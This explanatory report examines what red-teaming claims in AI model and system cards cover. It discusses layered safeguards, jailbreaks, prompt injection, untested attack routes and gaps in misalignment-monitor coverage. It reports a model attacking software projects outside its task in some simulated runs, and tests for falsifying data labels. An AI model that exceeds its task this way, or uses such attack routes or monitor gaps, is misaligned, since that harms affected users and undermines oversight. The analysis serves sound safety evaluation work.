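# What Red-Teaming Claims in AI Model Release Documents Cover

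## What red teaming is and where release documents report it

Red teaming means attacking a system, by hand or by program, to find its failures before others do. In AI, the system is usually built around a language model, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The attackers may be the developer's own staff, outside experts, or other AI models that generate attacks automatically. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2023 US executive order that defines red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". This definition is broad, since a flaw can be a biased answer, a leaked home address or usable help with a weapon.

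Developers describe their red teaming in a document they publish with each major release. This document is called a model card, or a system card if it also covers the safeguards around the model. In most of these documents, the developer claims to have red-teamed the model. Readers can learn very little from that claim alone, because it could refer to three days of open-ended questions from a few academics or to months of automated attacks on the finished product.

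### One harmful request and the layers it meets

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards that apply when a user asks the model for a program that would break into a company's servers.

OpenAI's first safeguard is training Astra to decline requests of this kind, including disguised ones. If a disguise works, separate programs called classifiers can still catch harmful content in the conversation. A fast classifier checks whether the conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, determines where the response falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that examine the model's internal activity instead of its words. When that activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the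 system stops sending text to the user until a further check clears or blocks it.

Account enforcement is based on the user's behaviour over many messages. Someone who keeps trying to chain exploits together may trigger an automated review, and in some cases a human one. OpenAI can then apply stricter blocking to the account, cut off some capabilities, or ban it.

Whether a model refuses a request can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI runs an access programme, Daybreak Blue, for verified security professionals, who sometimes need to write a small attack to prove that a flaw is real. On OpenAI's test of that task, Astra completed 2.4% of requests under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. The statement that "Astra refuses to write exploits" is therefore roughly true only under the standard safeguards.

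Anthropic, the developer of Claude, arranges its layers a little differently. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a probe screens the model's internal activity in all traffic and passes anything that appears related to cybersecurity to a language-model classifier. Their combined results determine whether to block the request. On most interfaces, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests instead. Fable and Mythos are one model under two names. Fable is available to the public, while vetted organisations can get Mythos, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch post for the first such pair in June, reports that under 5% of sessions trigger the safeguards on average. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes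 the same split for the pair released in November.

It is harder to say when someone has "broken" a system that has several layers of safeguards, because an attacker who talks the model out of its refusal may still have to get past a classifier. For biological weapons, OpenAI argues that a single response that slips past one layer is not the main worry, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. That seems reasonable for a long laboratory project, but it is less reassuring when an attacker needs only one good answer.

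### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to give help its developer meant to block. For example, a developer might train a model never to give away the ending of a certain detective novel. The model declines when a user asks who the murderer is. But when another user asks for the murderer's diary from the night of the crime, the model treats this as a creative writing exercise and names the murderer in the opening line. The diary request gets around the training because it doesn't ask the question directly.

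Some jailbreaks work for only one prohibited request or a small group of them. A universal jailbreak works for many without being redesigned for each, though developers differ on exactly what qualifies. OpenAI acknowledges that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built on deep learning, and says it aims to make finding them take a lot of time and resources. This goal is more modest than the phrase "robust to jailbreaks" might suggest.

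In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. For example, a shopper asks an AI agent to read reviews and choose a toaster. One of the pages contains a line, invisible to human readers, that instructs any AI to recommend a particular brand, and the agent recommends it. The harm here is small, but the same trick can leak data or move money when an agent can read email or make payments.

OpenAI calls the toaster case "indirect" prompt injection and uses "direct" for a user's attempt to override instructions from OpenAI or from the business that runs the product. The diary trick would count as direct if a bookshop had written the no-spoilers rule into its own assistant's instructions. The terminology is untidy, so it helps to check which attack a percentage refers to. A model can resist hidden instructions in web pages very well and still give in to a persistent user.

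### From a page or two to three hundred

Model cards were originally much smaller documents. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018, in print 2019), Mitchell and colleagues wanted buyers, regulators and other developers to be able to compare models on fairness as well as the usual measures of accuracy. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) gives the intended length as a page or two and mentions the two worked examples, a program that detects smiles and one that detects toxic comments. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the original card's nine headings, which include intended use, training data and ethical considerations, but not adversarial testing.

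AI developers adopted red teaming with models that generate text and images. OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched DALL-E 2, an image generator, in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues list the OpenAI system cards that describe the red teamers' work, beginning with GPT-4's in 2023. Release documents then grew quickly. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), an exercise for software testers, counts six pages of assessment in Anthropic's card for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 and more than 200 in the card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two months later, had 319 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is shorter, with a little over 200 pages.

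Red teaming is no easier to find in longer documents. The Astra card reports jailbreak results in a chapter on robustness, which covers the model without its production safeguards, and again much later in a part on safeguards, which covers the whole stack. The later part is a public summary of an internal report, from which OpenAI has removed details that might help attackers. Cards also change after release, so anyone who quotes one should note the date of the version. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026 and revised it on three later dates that month, once to correct health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, its hub for such documents, lists separate addenda for later variants of the model.

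### Three different tests in one document

A modern card puts three kinds of test side by side, and they answer different questions.

Capability tests measure what a model can do without safeguards, so developers switch the safeguards off or use a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. Anthropic reports that, with safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a full working exploit in 245 of 250 trials against a test version of the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. Anthropic gives no scores on such tests for Fable 5.1, the same model with the public safeguards on, because the classifiers fire every time and Opus 4.8 does the work instead. The Mythos result indicates how serious a safeguard failure could be, but not how likely one is.

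Safeguard tests measure whether someone who wants prohibited help can get it, and they are the only one of the three types that tests jailbreak resistance. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attackers, used one to question Fable 5.1 on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. The attacker extracted useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

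Alignment tests look for misbehaviour that no user asked for. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats malicious users and a model's own unauthorised actions as two separate routes to serious harm. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, Astra began to attack software projects outside the task while working on difficult hacking exercises. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak in Astra that met OpenAI's criteria. Both findings can be correct because nobody in the institute's simulation was trying to trick the model.

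The shared vocabulary makes these easy to mix up. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put Astra through six of what the card calls "red-team environments". None contained jailbreaks in the sense used here. One tested whether the model would falsify data labels during a research task. Searching the card for "red-team" will turn up both that passage and the jailbreak results. Anthropic's November card has a similar layout to OpenAI's. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through it part by part, with separate parts on cyber, safeguards, prompt injection and alignment.

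### What goes into a campaign

OpenAI's paper on external red teaming, by Ahmad and colleagues, describes decisions that a finished card tends to compress into a sentence. It begins with four purposes: finding new kinds of risk, stress-testing safeguards, borrowing expertise that the company lacks, and getting an independent opinion. Testers found a new kind of risk in GPT-4o, a model that can talk, when it sometimes imitated the user's own voice. Stress-testing of DALL-E 2 showed that visual stand-ins for sexual content could get past its filters, which OpenAI strengthened before release. A developer can truthfully say "external experts red-teamed the model" after pursuing any of the four purposes, but only stress-testing directly targets jailbreaks.

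A company chooses testers based on its threat model, which is a structured account of who might cause what harm to whom, and on open questions about the model being tested. OpenAI gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour by the model for GPT-4, and gave more weight to misleading images and bias for DALL-E 3. The company's own staff usually choose the initial areas to test because they see the early results, and outside testers can then add areas or make the existing ones more specific. An area that neither group thinks of will not be tested, and the release document will probably not mention the omission.

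The developer then picks the version that testers will see. An early snapshot without safeguards shows the model's raw ability but isn't what the public will use. A late version with most safeguards in place is closer to the public product but may still lack account enforcement. In the paper's comparison, only the released product fully represents the protection that users meet, but by then users already have access to it. The interface also matters, because direct programmatic access lets testers send attacks in bulk, while the ordinary chat window shows what a customer would experience. Some testers get open-ended instructions, and others get a fixed domain and threat.

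Red teaming produces a set of records, each with the prompt, the model's response, a category, and usually a severity rating. Staff must then decide whether each example breaks an existing policy and, if no policy covers it, whether to write one. Testers and the company do not always agree on these decisions. OpenAI often turns the examples it keeps into automated tests. For DALL-E 3, it used GPT-4 to produce many more prompts from the ones people had written. These tests are easy to repeat on later models, so a new card can report results based on earlier red teaming without any new attempts by human testers.

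The paper acknowledges that a campaign captures one moment and that a later update can make its findings obsolete. It treats disclosure as optional, saying a developer "might choose" to reveal which versions it tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and selected examples that influenced decisions. The list does not include hours of effort or the number of failed attacks.

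### Five questions to put to a claim

In its opening summary the Astra card credits part of OpenAI's confidence to "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing". To find out what a phrase like that covers, a reader has to go into the body of the card with five questions:

1. What did the testers attack: the bare model, the model with some of its safeguards, or the product that people actually use?
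2. Which routes of attack did they try, and which harms were they trying to bring about?
3. Who were they, what could they see that an ordinary user cannot, and how long did they have?
4. What did an attack have to achieve before anyone counted it as a success?
5. What did they find, and what did the developer do about it before release?

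## Checking which version of the system was tested

Every red-teaming result applies to a particular configuration, meaning the exact combination of model version, safeguards, settings and product that the testers attacked. An attack can work almost every time against one configuration and never against another, even when both have the same model name. OpenAI's cards from 2026 contain enough detail to match most results to a configuration, though the sentence that identifies the configuration is often some distance from the result.

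### Model-only and full-system results

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, covers three models: Sol (the most capable), Terra, and Luna (the cheapest). OpenAI's Astra card from September follows much the same plan, and in both cards, different chapters report tests of different parts of the system.

| Part of the card | What the testers attacked or measured |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks of difficult conversations | The model without system-level safeguards |
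| Jailbreak benchmarks | The model without production safeguards |
| Biology refusal scores | The model's responses only |
| Misuse monitor scores | The classifiers that flag harmful content |
| Automated red teaming | The model and its safeguards together |
| Outside red teaming | The model and its safeguards, through a special testing interface |

The biology refusal scores measure the model on its own, but they are easy to mistake for full-system results because they appear in each card's safeguards section, close to the full-system red teaming.

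The results of one attack on GPT-5.6 depended heavily on the configuration tested. OpenAI used automated searches to look for universal jailbreaks and tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of security tasks. With the safeguards' blocking turned off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without it. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks in the first campaign, and on none after OpenAI added more protections. Someone could therefore quote either 83% or 0% from the same page. The 0% also applies only to that attack, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found other universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

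In the Astra card, OpenAI tried a fixed set of jailbreak prompts on several models, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of those about high-risk biology. The test left out the classifiers, so this score doesn't show that the public could get dangerous biological advice from Sol on 94% of attempts. OpenAI had also generated the prompts with attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models, so low scores for those models are expected. The score does suggest that Sol depended heavily on its classifiers, because the model itself stopped very few of these attacks.

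High scores can mislead too. Two days before the Astra card came out, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests. The figure appears in a passage about the model layer, but OpenAI didn't state outright that the production safeguards were off until the card. Anyone who reads 91.5% as the whole product's success rate probably underrates it. Readers can make the opposite mistake by treating the clean result from the four private red-teaming firms as a fact about the model alone. Those firms also had to get past the classifiers, so their result doesn't show what Astra would do if a classifier failed.

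Full-system scores aren't reliably higher than scores for the model alone. On its own, Astra refused 98.2% of the most severe biology jailbreaks in OpenAI's fixed set. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with safeguards on, and the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. Adding classifiers is very unlikely to have made Astra more compliant. The two tests used different prompts and different rules for scoring a refusal, so the gap doesn't measure the classifiers' effect.

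Multiplying separate scores for the model and the monitor doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many attacks would get through both. Sol refused 59.0% of the fixed cyber jailbreaks, so 41.0% got past the model. In a separate test, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 80.6% of the cyber cases it should have caught and missed 19.4%. Multiplying 0.410 by 0.194 gives about 8%, but this would be the combined rate only if both tests used the same attacks and an attack that beats the model were no more likely than any other to beat the monitor. The tests used different material, and an attacker will look for inputs that beat both layers, such as a disguise that hides the purpose of a request from each of them. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together. This should help, but measuring how much requires testing attacks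 on the combined system.

### Changes between the test and the release

Developers often test a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, because the final version doesn't exist yet. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August 6 update to the July card, gives cybersecurity results for near-final checkpoints of new versions of Sol and Luna. OpenAI says it did no new training designed to improve cyber skills between those checkpoints and the final models. That is a good reason to trust the capability scores, but it wouldn't be enough for a jailbreak test, where late changes to refusal training would matter more.

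Settings can differ as well. For the August versions, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, where the model thinks least before answering, and its capability tests at the highest. It chose the low settings because most people use them. But the same update gave paying ChatGPT users a slider to make Sol think for longer, so the safety scores don't directly apply to users who turn it up.

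After the August update, two models also shared the name "GPT-5.6 Sol". ChatGPT got the new version, while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ChatGPT Work kept the July version. OpenAI tells them apart by month. Someone who jailbroke Sol in ChatGPT in mid-August was therefore attacking a different model from the one outside firms tested before the July launch. For the new versions, OpenAI reports new refusal and jailbreak benchmarks but no new red teaming of the safeguards, which it carried over from July.

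Carrying safeguards over is reasonable for a small update, but some of Sol's classifiers read the model's internal activity. OpenAI explained in July that it trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model because the patterns of activity differ. It didn't say in August whether it had retuned them for the new Sol.

A model's score can also change from one card to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.981 in simulated conversations about mental health, meaning that about 98% of its messages broke no safety policy. In the July card, GPT-5.5 scores 0.820 on the test of the same name, while the scores for three older models are unchanged. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures come from recent snapshots of each model, and elsewhere that its graders and datasets change. Either could explain the drop, so comparing models within one card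 is safer than tracking one model across several.

Safeguards may change while testers are still attacking them. Four private firms tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on June 3, and OpenAI kept changing the system in response to their findings. The testers used an interface that mirrored the product and also exposed some of the safeguards' workings. Attacks that failed in the final week are better evidence about the launched system than attacks that failed in the first, but OpenAI doesn't break the results down by date.

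OpenAI's own experts ran into a version of this problem while testing Astra's hacking skills. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a web browser, and the experts then discovered that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public release. They settled whether the attack could work on the public release by having Astra adapt it to that version, which took another 12 hours.

### The GPT-5.5 safeguard test

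AISI, an outside tester, could not verify whether the final configuration of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards worked, according to the card that OpenAI published on April 23, 2026. AISI's experts had earlier developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. The jailbreak drew prohibited content from the model on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards, but the version it provided to AISI had a configuration issue that prevented AISI from verifying the final one.

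Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a blog of links, posted AISI's own evaluation on April 30, so AISI had published it within about a week. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a news report on the evaluation, cites AISI for the same order of events, including the failed check at the end. AISI and OpenAI therefore appear to agree that this gap existed. OpenAI doesn't explain what the configuration issue was or how long before launch it arose.

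In the card's next paragraph, OpenAI says that the version it launched blocked every confirmed, high-severity cyber jailbreak "from these campaigns". These were campaigns by other outside red-teamers, which OpenAI describes under a separate heading. The wording doesn't cover AISI's jailbreak, though a quick reader could easily think it does.

AISI's result is strong evidence that an earlier version of the safeguards failed, but much weaker evidence about the version the public received. OpenAI changed the safeguards after seeing the attack and may well have blocked it, but AISI had not confirmed this when the card came out. The blocking of other people's jailbreaks is only weak evidence about this one. It would therefore be wrong to say either that OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 with a universal jailbreak still working or that AISI had verified the fix. "AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards before release"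 is accurate, but it omits that AISI found a universal jailbreak in an earlier version and had not confirmed that OpenAI fixed it.

### Results from a related model

Developers sometimes use one model's results as evidence about another. OpenAI treats its safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with extra parallel computation. That assumption is fairly safe, and OpenAI tested Pro separately where it thought the extra computation could change the risk.

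The assumption is weaker for models that share only a family name. On September 22, OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card as an appendix. They are different models from Astra and have the safeguards OpenAI had described for GPT-5.6. Without production safeguards, Astra refused 98.2% of the severe biology jailbreaks, GPT-6 Sol refused 81.3%, and GPT-6 Luna refused 73.0%. The appendix includes no red teaming of either model's safeguards. The clean result from the four private firms, reported in the same document, applies only to Astra.

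Safeguards can also differ between models in the same launch. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra the classifiers that read internal activity, but not Luna. It says it adapts the safeguards to what each model can do, and a weaker model may well need less protection. But the 0% success rate for the best universal jailbreak comes from tests on Sol, so it may not hold for Luna.

Occasionally a release document names the wrong model. In its passage on whether the model could speed up AI research, the GPT-5.5 card concludes that "GPT-5.4 Thinking did not meet our thresholds". GPT-5.5's results come directly below that sentence, so OpenAI presumably copied it from an earlier card.

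### One model in several products

The opening summary of the Astra card says that OpenAI has added misalignment monitoring to "all tool-using inference" in its external deployment. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions as it works, looks for signs that the model is going beyond the user's instructions, and can pause or end the conversation. Much later, the card says that OpenAI does not apply the monitor to Astra in the Chat Completions API, one of the interfaces through which other companies' software sends requests to OpenAI's models.

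OpenAI's reason is that this interface doesn't let the model reason and use tools at the same time. That probably makes a long unauthorised operation less likely, but the two kinds of access still aren't equivalent. Coverage is also partial in the Responses API, another OpenAI interface. When requests arrive there without a lasting record of the conversation, the monitor still checks them and can send alerts, but it can't join them into one sequence or pause the work automatically.

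This gap concerns the model's own unauthorised actions. A company running Astra through Chat Completions lacks a protection that the summary seems to promise. The interface isn't thereby open to jailbreaks, because OpenAI says that separate classifiers for biological and cyber misuse scan all conversations. Account enforcement can vary in a similar way. Companies that build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier for each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one abusive person. Without identifiers, OpenAI will find it harder to single that person out.

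A new product can also expose an old model to new attacks. On September 29, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and handle email and messages without waiting for a prompt. Astra's own prompt-injection scores could not show how dots would handle attacks, but OpenAI also tested the agents separately. In simulations, it sent dots 50,000 emails, including 16,600 attacks, and recorded no successful attacks. Human testers found weaknesses in how dots disclosed sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the agents' instructions and retested selected scenarios. It launched dots with some known vulnerabilities remaining because it judged them hard to exploit.

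Even within one product, vetted users may have looser rules than other customers, as with Daybreak Blue and Claude Mythos. OpenAI notes beneath the hacking scores in *Path to Astra* that some come from Daybreak Blue access, so those scores don't show what an ordinary customer could do.

### Matching a result to a configuration

For any result in a card, it helps to check the following before quoting it:

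- **Model:** the full name and month of release, and whether the testers had the final version, a checkpoint or a related model.
- **Safeguards:** whether classifiers could actually block anything. Phrases such as "without blocking" and "observation-only" mean that they couldn't.
- **Settings:** how much reasoning the model did, and what standing instructions it had. In OpenAI's workplace tests, giving GPT-5.6 Sol a written policy on when to ask for confirmation cut harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%.
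- **Timing:** whether the developer changed the safeguards after the last attack, and whether anyone repeated the attack afterwards.
- **Product and account:** where the testers reached the model, and whether they had standard or trusted access.

Sometimes the card doesn't make clear which version was tested. In the April GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI describes a jailbreak benchmark with attackers who adapt over several turns, but doesn't state whether the safeguards were on. OpenAI's general note that most results come from an "offline setting" doesn't settle the question. In the July card, OpenAI describes a very similar test as model-only, so the April test probably was too, but that is a guess.

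When a release document doesn't say which configuration was tested, it is safest to conclude only that some version of the system failed or withstood the testers' attacks. That version may have had fewer protections than the public gets, which could explain a successful attack, or more than a particular product has, which could explain a clean result. Neither result is evidence about the released product until the developer says what the testers attacked.

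## Checking which harms and routes of attack were in scope

Two red teams can attack the same configuration and test very different things. One might type requests in English for help with a biological weapon, while the other might hide text in a calendar invitation to try to make an agent leak email. To see what a red-teaming claim covers, it helps to list harms and routes of attack separately, then check which harms the testers tried to cause by each route.

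### The harms that get the most effort

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for many harms, but put far more effort into some than others. For hate, extremism, self-harm, gore, sexual content and illicit behaviour, the July card has benchmarks made from difficult real conversations. For biological, chemical and cyber misuse, OpenAI also wrote threat models, trained dedicated classifiers, brought in outside red teams and ran a very large automated search for universal jailbreaks. None of this extra work shows how easily someone could get the model to write harassing messages.

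The Astra card adds violence to the harms in its fixed set of jailbreak prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 21.6% of the moderate violence prompts and 48.3% of the severe ones, while Astra refused 94.7% and 98.3%. These scores are for the models alone. OpenAI also describes its own searches for jailbreaks in the model and safeguards together, but there it mentions only the cyber and biological safeguards and gives no matching result for violence.

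Other developers have similar but not identical lists of severe risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers cybersecurity, machine-learning research, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and the same four types of weapon. OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 in three main categories, which don't include manipulation: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

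A domain's place on such a list doesn't prove that anyone red-teamed it, because the developer may only have measured what the model can do there. The label "safety evaluation" doesn't prove that red teaming took place either. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* notes that its internal safety results come from automated evaluations, not from human evaluation or red teaming.

### Threat models narrow the list further

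Within each domain, developers concentrate on particular attackers and plans. The two main biological risks OpenAI considered for GPT-5.6 were that the model would help novices make and use known biological or chemical threats, and that it would help experts make and use known biological threats. OpenAI worked through one scenario, involving a respiratory virus, in depth and wrote broader scenarios for other pathogens. For Astra, it used three in-depth scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker. It withholds the details because they could help someone plan an attack. That is a good reason, but it prevents readers from checking which plans the scenarios leave out.

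In its July threat model for cybersecurity, OpenAI prioritizes three catastrophes: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a multibillion-dollar break-in at international banks. It also aims to stop moderately skilled people from attacking large numbers of poorly defended targets.

This threat model explains why OpenAI cares more about universal jailbreaks than about narrow ones. A serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and OpenAI argues that the effort required rises steeply for an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one. For example, if each new jailbreak worked 90% of the time, an attacker would have only about a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 exchanges without a failure. But real attackers can retry after a failure, and they can do some steps themselves or with a different model. The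 argument is therefore better evidence that narrow jailbreaks are laborious to use than that they are harmless.

OpenAI seems to have partly accepted this by September. In the Astra card, it still prioritizes reusable attacks, but it also tracks narrow jailbreaks that unlock an important step towards severe harm. The new threat model includes people who combine individually permitted steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools, as well as attackers who take over a trusted user's account.

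### Permitted and prohibited help

Even within a domain the testers covered, the developer's policy determines which answers can count as failures. OpenAI lets GPT-5.6 users study cybersecurity, debug code and look for vulnerabilities in code when a human leads the work. It prohibits developing advanced malware, as well as long automated hunts for vulnerabilities and chained attacks on other people's live systems. Permitted and prohibited requests can concern the same subject but differ in how much of the work the model does, at what scale, and against whose computers.

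A screenshot of GPT-5.6 explaining a software flaw may not show a failure under OpenAI's rules, even if the explanation would help an attacker. The rules for biology are stricter in some places than outsiders might expect. OpenAI's classifiers are meant to block some help with laboratory work that has legitimate uses, such as improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin, unless the user belongs to a vetted organisation.

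The boundary between allowed and disallowed answers also varies by account. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary for accounts it considers risky, which rules out most of the dual-use cyber help that other customers can get. Daybreak Blue loosens the boundary for verified defenders. Users under 18 have stricter rules on matters such as sexual content and dangerous challenges. The same answer could therefore be a failure for a teenager or a flagged account but acceptable for everyone else.

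A developer could thus report fewer failures after relaxing its policy, even if the model's answers stayed the same. The reverse can also happen. OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledges that this interferes with some harmless work. Before comparing failure rates, it helps to check whether the policies prohibit the same things.

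### Ten minutes or five hours

The time it takes to jailbreak a model can depend heavily on which harm is tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) reported that the institute's experts needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on the biological requests its developer had set out to block, but about ten minutes on other harmful requests.

A reassuring model card and an alarming social media post can both be accurate. Suppose a developer invests heavily in safeguards against a small set of requests and reports that they held. On launch day, someone posts toxic output from a category that never had those safeguards and that the card's claim didn't cover.

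AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the same month, gives two further reasons for the gap. Extra monitoring models may cover only one kind of misuse, which leaves other kinds with less protection. Categories with few legitimate uses are also easier to defend, because the developer can block more without annoying honest users. Even within a well-defended category, AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

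Another ten-minute figure from AISI is easy to confuse with this one. The institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. It got past the first system's safeguards in ten minutes with a publicly known attack, but needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak for the second. The UK government's press release of December 18, 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement in the time needed to get round a model's safety rules, but leaves out the word "biological". AISI says that progress outside biology was much more limited, but a reader of the press release could easily conclude that AI systems in general had become 40 times harder to jailbreak.

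Davies calls these times a "pretty rough" measure and says the team is working on better ones. The times come from experts, who had jailbroken every model they tried, and AISI expects novices would take far longer.

The newer figures are about cybersecurity. AISI needed six hours for its universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the July launch, often "within hours". Some remained effective throughout long hacking tasks. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI gives no comparable time for biology or for less protected harms, so we can't tell from these results whether the thirtyfold gap has shrunk.

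### Routes of attack

An attacker who fails by one route can try another, so a clean result says most about the routes that the testers actually used. Most of the common ones can be illustrated with the no-spoilers model from earlier, which must never name the murderer:

- **Single prompts:** the user asks once, perhaps in disguise.
- **Long conversations:** the user starts with innocent questions about the plot and works towards the ending, adjusting to each answer.
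- **Images:** part of the request is in a picture, such as a photographed page.
- **Other languages:** the user asks in a language that the safeguards handle badly.
- **Text placed in the model's answer:** some programming interfaces let a customer write the first words of the reply. If these are "The murderer is", the model may simply complete the sentence.
- **Tool results:** the instruction to reveal the ending is in a web page or file that the model reads.
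- **Split tasks:** one account asks which guests had a key to the library, and another asks which of them had no alibi. Neither asks who did it.
- **Fine-tuning and open weights:** the attacker trains the model further, or downloads its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and changes them directly.

The table below shows what OpenAI reports about these routes for three sets of models, with long tasks that use tools as a separate row. "No test reported" means that OpenAI mentions no such test where it describes the models' robustness and safeguards, though testers may still have tried the route.

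| Route | GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | GPT-6 Sol and Luna (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompts | Refusal tests, partly from red teamers' prompts | Fixed jailbreak prompts | Fixed jailbreak prompts |
| Long conversations | Attackers that adapt over several turns | Attackers that adapt over several turns | Attackers that adapt over several turns |
| Long tasks with tools | Best universal jailbreak, tried on hacking tasks | Old and new jailbreaks, tried on exploit-writing tasks | No test reported |
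| Images | Harmful requests combining text and images | Harmful requests combining text and images | Harmful requests combining text and images |
| Other languages | No test reported | No test reported | No test reported |
| Text placed in the model's answer | No test reported | No test reported | No test reported |
| Tool results | Attacks through connected apps, search and function calls | Automated attacks and a Gray Swan test | Automated attacks |
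| Split tasks | No test reported | Named in the threat model, but no test reported | No test reported |
| Fine-tuning | No test reported | No test reported | No test reported |
| Open weights | Not applicable, as the weights are private | Not applicable, as the weights are private | Not applicable, as the weights are private |

A filled cell can still leave out the harm a reader cares about. OpenAI's image test for GPT-5.6 covers hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content, but not biology or cybersecurity. Images could matter a great deal in biology. AISI tested models on the kind of photograph a beginner might take in a laboratory, such as one of a contaminated dish, and in mid-2025 found for the first time that models gave better advice than experts. OpenAI doesn't say whether its outside red teams tried images, so the card gives little reason to assume that the biological safeguards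 work as well on photographs as on text.

The missing language tests matter for a similar reason. AISI points out that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it can interpret a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't, because the monitor then doesn't flag the attack. OpenAI's classifiers that read the model's internal activity might be harder to evade in this way, but without a test that is a guess.

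To counter users who split a prohibited task into parts, OpenAI has given its monitors more context on high-risk users, in addition to its usual account enforcement. It doesn't report an exercise in which red teamers divided such a task among several accounts to see whether anyone noticed. A threat model that includes a route of attack usefully shows that the developer has considered it, but not that the route was tested.

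Leaving a route of attack out of a release document may be harmless if the product doesn't allow it. For example, if customers can't write the start of the model's answer, the red team doesn't need to test that attack. But a red team that only sends prompts to an open-weight model has skipped the easiest attack and the most important one to test, which is modifying the model itself. According to AISI, attackers can cheaply remove a downloaded model's trained refusals and switch off any monitoring around it, and the developer can't patch a copy that it doesn't host. Access to fine-tuning can also create weaknesses that are difficult to fix.

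Results can differ by route even for similar harms. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. In the same card, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That claim is about the most serious failures, so it doesn't conflict with the weaker results on ordinary harmful requests.

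A test limited to a few harms can still miss routes of attack, as an outside test from July shows. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes how researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, recombined them automatically, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. They tested only cyber misuse and weapons-related harms. They found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that an attacker using their tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. However, AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing.

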